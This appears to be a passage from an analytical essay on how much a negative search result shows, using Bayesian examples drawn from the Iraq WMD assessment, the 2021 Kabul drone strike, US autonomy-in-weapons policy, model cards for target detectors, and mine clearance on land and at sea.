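An invented example shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 45% chance that a country has banned weapons that inspectors could find, and a 45% chance that it has banned weapons hidden too well for them to find. If the weapons are findable, the inspectors will find them 90% of the time, and they never raise a false alarm. They search and find nothing.

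| Possibility | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that inspectors could find | 45% | 7.6% |
| Weapons hidden too well for them | 45% | 75.6% |
| No weapons | 10% | 16.8% |

When a search finds nothing, the probability of well-hidden weapons rises from 45% to 76%, but the total probability of weapons falls from 90% to 83%. An analyst who thinks only about concealment could wrongly conclude from the first change that finding nothing had made weapons more likely.

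As with a completely hidden vehicle, repeating the search has little effect. The total cannot fall below 82% unless someone tests the analyst's assumption about weapons that inspectors could never find.

If finding weapons would be strong evidence that they exist, failing to find any must be at least some evidence that they don't. With the same 90% prior, suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding weapons if they exist and never raises a false alarm. A find would raise the probability that they exist to 100%, and a failure would lower it to 86%. Failures in ten independent searches would lower it to 20%.

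The agencies were therefore right not to treat the lack of evidence as proof that Iraq had no weapons, but they were wrong to be so confident that it did. The WMD Commission found failings at every stage of the work and stressed that analysts "could not analyze data that they did not have". It also criticised the agencies for not making clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. Weak collection meant a low probability of detection, so by Bayes' rule the missing evidence should have left analysts close to their prior, and they needed good reasons for that prior.

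Concealment was probably not the only reason for the error. The Carnegie Endowment says the change from earlier assessments to the October 2002 one suggests, but does not prove, that policymakers began to unduly influence the intelligence agencies. We cannot tell from this case how much of the mistake came from reasoning about missing evidence and how much from political pressure or bad sources.

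### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in a Kabul compound. The strike team believed it had found an attacker. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings to the press that November. He found no negligence or violation of law. His report is classified, so most of what the public knows about it comes from that briefing.

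US officials at first said they had assessed that no women or children were at risk, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. But the drone video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. CBS News reports that nobody noticed the child at the time. In Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said, who had watched the video, describes the child as "100% not obvious" and says that viewers would have had to be looking for the child.

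Said already knew what had happened when he watched the video, so his seeing a child does not show how likely the team was to notice that child. The video also showed only one child at that point, although seven children died. The others may have been indoors, in the car or not yet in the compound. Even a viewer who counted everyone visible would have missed most of the children at risk.

Said told reporters that this was the first confirmed sign of children. Even a careful search ten minutes earlier might therefore have correctly found no children in view, and that result could have been out of date by the launch.

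Said partly blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. He told Stars and Stripes (2021) and other media that an attack on US forces three days earlier had put the team under great stress. He explained that once people see someone as suspicious, they start to see everything that person does as suspicious.

A team watching a suspected attacker may not be searching for children, even if children appear in the same picture. It can truthfully report that it saw none, but the report is weak evidence that none were there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that a family compound contains a child. If the viewers would notice a child 20% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, seeing none lowers the probability only to 66%. If a dedicated search with the same false alarm rate would notice a child 90% of the time,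 seeing none lowers it to 20%. Even 20% may be far too high to justify a strike, because the strike could kill a child.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a better assessment of whether civilians are present. The crews operating the surveillance platforms had been able to add context only through a secure chat. The Hill reports that Said also recommended having someone on the strike team play devil's advocate.

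Someone who looks only for civilians, before hearing what the team thinks of the suspect, would probably provide a more independent check. The Fort Sill experiments suggest a similar advantage for people who look at an image before seeing the automated aid's answer. But a better search for civilians would have fixed only part of the failure in Kabul, because the team had also mistaken an aid worker for an attacker.

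### How the errors differ, and how common they are

An instruction to distrust negative results would not have prevented all three errors. It might have helped the team in Kabul, which gave too much weight to seeing no civilians, but it would probably have made the Iraq weapons assessments worse, because those analysts gave too little weight to finding no weapons. In the launcher hunt, commanders already knew that launchers were escaping, but they believed too many claims of success.

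| Case | What people did not find or see | What officials believed | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher hunt, 1991 | Most of the launchers | That attacks had destroyed many launchers | At least 19 survived, and investigators could confirm no kills from the air |
| Iraq's weapons, 2002–03 | Weapons stockpiles | That Iraq had weapons | Search teams found no stockpiles |
| Kabul, 2021 | A child in the video | That no women or children were at risk | The strike killed seven children and three men |

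A measured probability of detection would have helped in each case. The Air Force had come close to measuring one for the launchers, and the result should have made anyone doubt that a patrol finding nothing meant no launchers were there. The available accounts of the other two cases mention no such test. It would have been hard to run one for a hidden weapons programme, but testers can measure how often strike teams notice children in drone video by showing them recordings in which the testers already know whether children are present.

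These cases cannot show how often such errors happen. Each is well documented because it had serious consequences and later evidence exposed the mistake. An inquiry seldom follows when a patrol correctly reports an empty valley, or when it misses a vehicle and nobody ever learns that the vehicle was there. If an army held ten inquiries into strikes that killed unseen civilians, it might have carried out a hundred strikes in total or ten thousand, and many other strikes might have killed unseen civilians without being investigated.

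The launcher hunt comes closest to showing how often a search missed its targets, because every launch revealed a launcher that the coalition had failed to stop. But the count of 88 launches leaves out launchers that stayed hidden and never fired.

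## What operators are told about misses, and the rules for declaring an area clear

An operator whose screen shows no detections needs to know how often the system misses the kind of target they are looking for. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons requires tests and training that could supply this figure, but it does not specifically require anyone to measure it or tell operators what it is. Mine-clearance organisations have more explicit rules for declaring an area clear, because people will walk or sail through it afterwards.

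### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous systems, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon system whose software points out possible targets to its operator counts as semi-autonomous, so the directive applies to aided target recognition on an armed drone.

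The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. The same detector could therefore be covered on an armed drone but not on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, although troops may rely on negative results from either. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would probably bring more detectors under the directive.

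The directive requires realistic tests of systems, both during development and in conditions like those of actual use. Together with training, these tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as expected against opponents who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". These presumably include camouflage, though the directive does not name it.

The Department of Defense's 2012 wording was firmer, requiring testing and training to "ensure" that systems would work as expected. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the newer wording a softer requirement. The newer wording is also closer to what a test can show, since a system that finds all 30 hidden vehicles in a test could still have a miss rate of 9.5%. But the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds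 of risk and reliability, without setting any.

The directive mainly addresses attacks on the wrong people or objects. It defines failure broadly, as any loss of intended function, and lists decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes. However, it defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. If a detector misses a tank and nobody fires, there is no unintended engagement, so the miss would matter mainly as a weakness in the system's performance.

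A missed civilian, by contrast, could lead to an unintended engagement, because the definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. For example, a strike on a compound where the system failed to show a child could count. Testers who follow the directive closely therefore have more reason to measure how often a system misses civilians than how often it misses camouflaged vehicles, even though a convoy commander worried about an ambush needs the figure for vehicles.

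The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand and that gives them "transparent feedback on system status". A screen that looks the same whether the software searched a field or skipped it arguably fails this requirement. But the directive does not mention search coverage, and a developer might claim to meet it with a light that shows the software is running.

The military services must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions, including those an opponent may create. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring that operators learn about misses. A trainer could try to comply by warning that the software "may have difficulty with camouflaged vehicles", but that warning would be true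 of both a detector that finds 80% of such vehicles and one that finds 20%. If the chance that a camouflaged vehicle is present was 50% before the search and the false alarm rate is 5%, a blank result leaves a 17% chance of a vehicle with the better detector and a 46% chance with the worse one.

In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) call a person's trust in a machine calibrated when it matches the machine's actual abilities. They found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied this trust directly, and that most effort went into technical features meant to make systems trustworthy. Their survey is five years old, but the idea of calibration applies to negative results, because an operator whose trust in a system's alerts is well calibrated can still trust it far too much when it reports no targets in an area.

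Konaev and colleagues also describe a soldier in a partly unmanned convoy who needs to ask what the system would do if it met an obstacle. The equivalent question for a detector is whether it would have marked a truck under a particular group of trees. The formulas that Ralph and colleagues fitted to infrared images were an early attempt to answer it.

A measured miss rate also goes out of date when developers change the software. The directive requires testers to confirm that a system using AI can learn quickly from new data, which would help if an opponent began painting its trucks with stripes. After the first operational tests, the department must test any changes to make sure they have not degraded "critical safety features", a term the directive does not define. Retraining could make a detector better at finding striped trucks but worse at finding trucks under nets. If nobody repeats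 the test with nets, operators will be using the wrong miss rate.

### The 2026 changes and what the public can read

The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The new version was still not public in late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

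The same memorandum gave officials 120 days, or until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A low miss rate would be evidence of a detector's reliability if measured on images like those used in training, and of its robustness if measured under an unfamiliar type of net. The memorandum does not specify what the testing methods must measure, but requiring both figures would give operators much of what they need.

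The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI, and a plan that should include a test range for national security uses. A range could help testers measure misses, because they would know where they had put the targets.

The military has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a document approved in April 2026 that foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A person who monitors only those actions would not learn about targets the AI missed. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

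Rules outside the United States are also unsettled. Segye Ilbo, citing anonymous sources who spoke to the Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft text at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in early September. One deleted passage required AI weapons to operate predictably and reliably. Another required a person to review the targets AI had selected before an attack, though this review would not have revealed targets the AI had missed.

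| Document | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version | The full text |
| Update to the directive | Nothing by late September 2026 |
| Standard AI testing methods | Only what officials decide to publish after review |
| Targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 | Only the 2018 version, although the new one is unclassified |

Armies have a good reason not to publish detailed miss rates, because an opponent could use results broken down by type of cover to learn which cover works best. This is no reason to withhold the figures from operators, but so little is public that outsiders cannot tell whether operators receive them.

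### A model card for negative results

A short, standard document could give operators the figures without making them read a full test report. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card describes a trained model, its intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and its known limitations. It also breaks down test results by the factors that may affect them. One example card covers software that detects smiling faces and gives separate error rates by age and gender.

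For a military detector, the most important factors would be the type of cover, the target's size in pixels, the sensor, the viewing angle and the season. This invented card includes only the first. The last column assumes a 50% prior, a 5% false alarm rate and the highest plausible miss rate at 95% confidence.

| Cover | Vehicles tested | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Probability of a vehicle after a blank result |
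|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6 | 4% | 4% |
| Netting | 30 | 3 | 24% | 20% |
| Trees in summer | 10 | 0 | 26% | 21% |
| Roof | 0 | Not tested | Unknown | 50% if the roof hides everything |

If the card gave only percentages, an operator would see a miss rate of 0% for trees and trust it too much, without knowing that the testers tried only ten vehicles there. The row for roofs matters even though it contains no result, because without it an operator could assume that the overall miss rate applied to roofs.

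The card also needs to show the threshold and the software version. If operators can raise the threshold, the card should give the miss rate at each setting or show which setting the figures are for.

The card for the smile detector includes the false omission rate, the share of negative results that are wrong. Like the negative predictive value, this rate depends on how common targets were in the test. A card for military use should therefore give the miss rate and the false alarm rate, which the operator can combine with an estimate of how likely a target is to be present.

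A complete card would take 7,200 trials if testers used 30 vehicles for each of the 240 combinations of five types of cover, four target sizes, three sensors and four seasons. The next software update would then put many of the results in doubt. Testers could estimate some combinations from others, but this is risky because factors can reduce detection much more together than separately, as low contrast and heavy clutter do in the Army's model of human observers. The card should show which figures were measured and which were estimated.

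A good card would not guarantee good decisions either. In the experiments on stated reliability, people sometimes used the information well and sometimes relied too heavily on the aid. A short card might also leave out the condition that matters on a given day. But without measured miss rates, operators have to guess how often the system misses targets.

### Showing which ground the system searched

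The operator also needs to know which ground the software has searched. Suppose a drone flies over 100 squares, each with a 10% chance of containing a vehicle, and cloud hides 30 of them. The software searches the other 70 with a detection probability of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On average, it marks about 9 squares and leaves 61 blank.

| Squares without a mark | Number | Chance of a vehicle in each | Expected vehicles |
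|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, nothing reported | 61 | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Not searched | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |

The software never searched 30 of the 91 unmarked squares, and those 30 contain about two thirds of the vehicles in all 91. On a display that shows only alerts, all 91 squares look the same. Shading the 30 unsearched squares would show the operator where to send the next flight, without any improvement in the detector.

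A map that marks squares only as "searched" or "not searched" could still mislead, because the software may have searched a road and a wood equally thoroughly but with very different chances of finding a vehicle. A more useful map would show the estimated probability of detecting a target the operator chooses, such as a truck under a net. It could use the miss rates on the model card and mark a square "unknown" where the card has no result. It should also show when the system last searched each square.

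On such a map, colours based on a few tests could look as certain as colours based on thousands. If the detection probability for woods comes from a test with ten vehicles, the map should indicate the small sample, for example with a paler shade.

### What human analysts learn to look for

Human analysts learn to look for traces as well as objects. In the first lesson of a US Army course, *Detect Camouflage and Analyze Defensive Measures on Aerial Imagery*, the section *Camouflage Detection* explains that human activity leaves marks on the ground and that a military unit's marks differ from those of civilians.

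The most common signs are tracks, dug earth and debris. Flattened grass reflects light differently from standing grass, and cut branches change colour as they wilt. Analysts also compare images of the same place from different times. If tank tracks lead to a building but not away, a tank may be hidden inside or in the building's shadow.

This kind of search can find targets that a vehicle detector is bound to miss, because a roof hides a tank but not the tracks it left outside. In the earlier example of a vehicle that may be hidden, three negative passes by the software left a 23% chance that it was there. Suppose an analyst then looks for tracks. If a vehicle is present, the analyst finds tracks 60% of the time, whether or not the vehicle is hidden. If none is present, the analyst finds tracks 20% of the time, because other vehicles have driven past. (These rates are invented.) Finding no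 tracks lowers the probability that the vehicle is there to 13%, and finding some raises it to 47%.

For comparison, a fourth negative pass by the software would lower the probability only to about 20%. But a lack of tracks is useful evidence only on ground that would show them. On rock or a paved road, a vehicle may leave no visible tracks. Tracks can also remain after the vehicle has left.

The lesson *Detect Camouflage on Aerial Imagery* requires trainees to detect and identify camouflage in accordance with three Army publications, but sets no measurable standard for misses, such as the share of hidden targets they must find. Newer training may differ, since the course covers photographic film and uses radar images from two types of aircraft that left US service long ago.

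Much of what analysts know may never have reached a manual. A careers page, Civil Air Patrol's *imagery photography*, describes the harder parts of the work as an oral tradition that analysts pass on through a kind of apprenticeship, with little written training material. The page is a weak source, but if it is right, this knowledge would be harder to build into software, and an army that replaces analysts with software could lose it without realising.

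### Land release in humanitarian mine clearance

Humanitarian deminers must decide when people can return to a field, although no search can prove that every mine has gone. IMAS 07.11, the International Mine Action Standard on land release, requires "all reasonable effort" to find and remove explosive items. An organisation has met this requirement when committing more resources would be unreasonable given the results it could expect.

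The standard uses different terms for land that people have examined in different ways.

| Term | What happens before release |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | Staff study records, interview residents and visit the area without searching the ground, and conclude that there is no evidence of explosive items |
| Reduced | Teams investigate the ground, for example with detectors, dogs or machines, and find no evidence of explosive items in that part |
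| Cleared | Teams search the specified area to a specified depth and remove or destroy the explosive items they find |

These terms show a later reader what kind of evidence supports the decision. If a military report uses "clear" both for a valley a drone crossed once and for a wood soldiers searched on foot, the reader can't tell which kind of search took place.

The reasoning behind "all reasonable effort" resembles the test for whether to look at an image again, which weighs the effort of looking against the risk it could remove. Suppose searching a hectare again costs €5,000. If the chance of finding a mine is 1 in 100, deminers would spend an average of €500,000 per mine found. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, they would spend €500 million. Long before the chance fell that low, they could prevent more injuries by working in another field.

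The word "reasonable" is vague, so national authorities have to decide what it means in their own conditions. An organisation short of money might stop early and call its effort reasonable. Written criteria and records are the main protection against this, because they let someone else check what the organisation did and why it stopped.

The standards also account for residual risk, the risk that remains after all reasonable effort. Governments are expected to have a policy on who is liable if a mine later injures someone on released land. If new evidence appears, the authorities can treat the land as hazardous again, even if the organisation did everything the rules required.

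Quality checks take place before, during and after demining. Before they start, deminers pass a metal detector over a test piece to check that it works. Operators of an image detector could run a similar check by putting a vehicle under a net in the wood the drone is about to search and seeing whether the software reports it. One vehicle is too few to give a reliable miss rate, but if the software missed it, the operator would know not to trust a blank result from that wood.

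Inspectors may also search part of a finished field again. If one mine remains and they search a random tenth of the field using a method that detects 95% of mines, they have only a 9.5% chance of finding it. They are much more likely to discover careless work. If a team left pieces of metal in a third of its lanes, inspectors who checked ten random lanes would have a 98% chance of finding some. Similarly, checking a sample of the squares that a detector left blank can reveal a high miss rate but will probably not find the last hidden vehicle.

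Software can also look for mines in drone images, but a visible-light image can show only mines on the surface or craters that suggest a minefield, not buried mines. Suppose that 70% of mines are buried and that the software finds 90% of those on the surface. Its overall detection probability is then 27%. With a 50% prior and a 5% false alarm rate, an image with no detections lowers the probability of a mine only to 43%. Drone images are therefore better for deciding where teams should search than for replacing the ground search.

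### Estimating the mines left at sea

Navies clear mines in two main ways. In minehunting, crews use sonar to look for individual mines and then destroy the ones they find. In minesweeping, they tow equipment that cuts mines loose or sets them off. Either way, planners need to estimate how many mines remain and how dangerous they are to the next ship.

Suppose that there is a 50% chance that an enemy has mined a channel and that, if so, the number of mines follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with an average of 10. Sonar finds each mine independently with a probability of 90%, and there are no false alarms. If the channel is mined, the chance of finding nothing is

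e^(−10 × 0.9) = e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000

Finding nothing would therefore lower the probability that the channel is mined from 50% to about 0.01%. But if the crew finds nine mines, an average of one remains, and the chance that none remains is only e^(−1), or about 37%. Under the Poisson model, the average number left would be the same if the crew had found five mines or fifteen. Finding many mines shows that the sonar works, but not that fewer are left.

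Concealment changes the first result far more than the second. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the mines, if any, are of a type that the sonar finds only 10% of the time. The chance of finding nothing in a mined channel is then

0.8 × e^(−9) + 0.2 × e^(−1) = 0.074

Finding nothing now leaves a 7% chance that the channel is mined, several hundred times the earlier figure. Any remaining minefield almost certainly consists of the hard type and would have nine mines left on average. If each mine had a 5% chance of damaging a passing ship, the risk to the next ship would be 7% × (1 − e^(−0.45)), or about 2.5%.

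The same reasoning applies to a group of vehicles. If ten tanks are hidden separately, a detector that finds half of such tanks will probably find at least one. If the same kind of net covers them all and the detector cannot detect tanks through it, it may miss every one. A negative result can therefore be strong evidence against the presence of a scattered or varied group, but weak evidence against the presence of a group that uses the same concealment.

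Sweeping can also miss mines that count passing ships and explode only after a set number. If the setting is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, and each sweep counts as one ship, five sweeps will set off only half of these mines on average. If the probability that such a mine was present started at 50%, five sweeps without an explosion would lower it to 33%. A crew that did not allow for the counter would be much more confident that no mine was there.

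Two searches can also provide an estimate of what both of them missed, through a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find b targets in common, and each finds some that the other does not, the estimated number that both missed is

(found only by the first × found only by the second) / b

If two searches find the same 4 targets, and the first also finds 4 that the second missed while the second finds 2 that the first missed, the formula gives 4 × 2 / 4 = 2. This is the estimated number of targets that both searches missed. An army could apply this method to a detector and an analyst who search the same images separately, without knowing where the targets are. It would still have to confirm that the reported objects were real targets.

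The estimate is too low when some targets are hard for both searchers. In the earlier example of an aid and a person, half of the targets were hidden. The aid found 90% of exposed targets and 20% of hidden ones, and the person found 70% and 40%. Among 100 targets, both would find 35.5 on average, each would find 19.5 that the other missed, and both would miss 25.5. The formula's estimate of the number both would miss is only 10.7. A high estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than a low one is as reassurance.

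### Targets that move and opponents that adapt

Mine clearance can support a stronger claim of absence than image search, partly because the problem usually changes more slowly.

| | Land release | Naval mine clearance | Military image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Mines mostly stay in place, though floods can shift them | Most mines stay in place, but some drift | Vehicles can arrive or leave within minutes |
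| Opponent's response | Usually limited unless fighting resumes | An enemy may lay more mines | An opponent may change its routes or camouflage |
| Usual reason to stop | The team has made all reasonable effort | The remaining risk to ships is acceptable | The aircraft has to leave or the commander has to decide |

The table simplifies each field. Naval crews may also have to stop early in wartime, and mines can be designed to defeat detectors. But a humanitarian team can usually return to a doubtful patch of ground the next day and expect the same mines to be there.

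A miss rate measured accurately in a trial can mislead if the opponent adapts. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles under one kind of cover and 50% under another. In a trial with equal numbers of each, its detection probability is 70%. Assuming a 5% false alarm rate, a blank result then lowers the probability that a vehicle is present from 50% to 24%. If the opponent uses only the more effective cover, the detection probability falls to 50%, and the same blank result lowers the probability only to 34%. If an opponent may know the detector's weaknesses, a commander should plan with the miss rate for the most effective cover that the opponent could realistically use.

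Movement limits how long any declaration remains valid. Let p be the probability of a vehicle in a square just after a negative result, and P the usual probability for such a square. If vehicles come and go at a steady random rate, the probability after t hours is

P − (P − p) × e^(−t/T)

where T is the time it takes for about 63% of the search's effect to disappear. Suppose that P is 20%, p is 2% and T is 6 hours.

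| Time since the search | Probability of a vehicle |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | 2% |
| 1 hour | 5% |
| 6 hours | 13% |
| 24 hours | 20% |

A commander with a limit of 5% could treat the square as empty for about 65 minutes. If a poorer detector left a 4% chance of a vehicle, the chance would reach the limit after about 23 minutes. T is hard to estimate, and vehicles may move mostly at night or just after a drone has left, so the real time could be shorter. A report that declares a square clear therefore needs an expiry time as well as the time of the search.
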